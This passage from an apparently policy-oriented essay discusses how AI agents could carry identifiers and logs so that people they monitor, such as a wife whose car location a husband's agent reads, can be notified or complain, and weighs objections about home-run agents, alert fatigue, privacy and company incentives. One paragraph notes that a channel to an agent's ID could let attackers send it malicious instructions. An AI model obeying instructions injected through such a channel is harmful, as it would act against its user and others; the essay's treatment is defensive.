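| Web Bot Auth signature | Which published key signed the request | Nothing directly | IETF draft with some early use |
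| Agent description file | What the operator has written about its agent | A contact address, if she knows which agent it is | Individual draft for websites; A2A is in use between agents |
| Security.txt | Where to report a security flaw | A contact address, if she knows the provider | Published specification, in use |

The Web Bot Auth group had planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026. On 1 September its main document was still an Internet-Draft, although the draft lists public implementations and accommodates services that already use an older version.

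### Proposals that mention other people

The workshop that Jenkins and colleagues report on came closer to third-party notice. One research direction it identified was "self-accountable" agents, which would flag potentially unfair actions and alert "relevant parties" before risky decisions. The report does not define relevant parties or explain how an agent would reach them, so a husband's agent might well consider only him relevant.

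Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving users, auditors and affected people separate views of an action, all linked to the same identifier. In the car case, the husband might see the whole task and his wife only the readings of the car's location. If she complained, the provider could use the identifier to find the right record. Someone would still have to send her view to her, and the car maker is the best candidate.

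Even if she had the identifier, she might not be allowed to use it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether someone who has an agent's ID should be able to contact the agent. An attacker could use such a channel to send the agent malicious instructions, so a complaints address that reaches the provider's staff would be safer. Agent description files already have a field that could hold it. A delegation token could carry the same address, so that the car maker could copy it into the wife's log.

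### Objections

Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on a home computer, where no provider could add an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. A stalker would not sign up, though honest users might. They also suggest limiting how often software without an ID can use a service, but this would do little to prevent stalking because one request each evening is enough to follow somebody's movements.

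Even a home-made agent has to get the location from the car maker, so a log of every reading would include the agent's readings, with or without an ID. The car maker could also refuse requests from unidentified software, much as a finding network could refuse to locate a rogue tag. However, the car maker might not recognise an agent that imitates a person using the app. Neither measure would work in the profile case if the agent could read the posts without signing in.

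Others may object that notices would burden people whose agents do nothing wrong. An agent that checks every 15 minutes whether the car has finished charging, and reads its location each time, would generate 672 alerts a week. The car maker could combine these into one weekly entry and send an alert only when a new agent gained access or an existing one began regular checks. Chan and colleagues would likewise reserve ID requirements for services with large effects, such as those that handle big payments or let agents contact people. But silent monitoring involves neither big payments nor contact, so a rule to protect outsiders would also have to cover services that reveal someone's location or control their front door.

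Identifiers could also expose the agent's user. Chan and colleagues warn that outside companies could recognise the same agent in different places, as they do with cookies, and build a picture of its user's life. Jenkins and colleagues describe the underlying problem that records needed to hold an agent accountable can themselves become a form of surveillance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could keep the user's identity and disclose it only for good reason. The wife would lose little under this arrangement, because she could probably guess whose agent was reading the family car's location.

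In the profile case, hiding the user's name may not be enough. A woman who has left a violent man might have an agent check his public posts for signs that he has moved to her town. If the social network told him that an agent was reading his page every day, he might guess that it was hers and realise that she was still afraid of him. Automatically notifying everyone whose posts an agent reads regularly would put her in danger. This is a strong reason to send automatic notices only when an agent accesses non-public data or changes what someone can do, and to have a person review cases like hers.

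The hardest objection to answer is that companies have little reason to take part. Online services do have an interest in identifying agents, because it would help them catch fraud. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to play it. But a service would gain nothing by telling the wife in the car case about her husband's agent, and it might lose him as a customer.

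Chan and colleagues point out that encryption became normal on websites without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned users about unencrypted sites. Phone makers might apply similar pressure by requiring any app that reveals a shared car's location to keep a log for all the car's drivers. Phone makers have more to gain from this than car makers, since the wife may be their customer too. Legislators could impose the same requirement on every car maker, so that none would lose business to a rival whose app kept the husband's checks secret.
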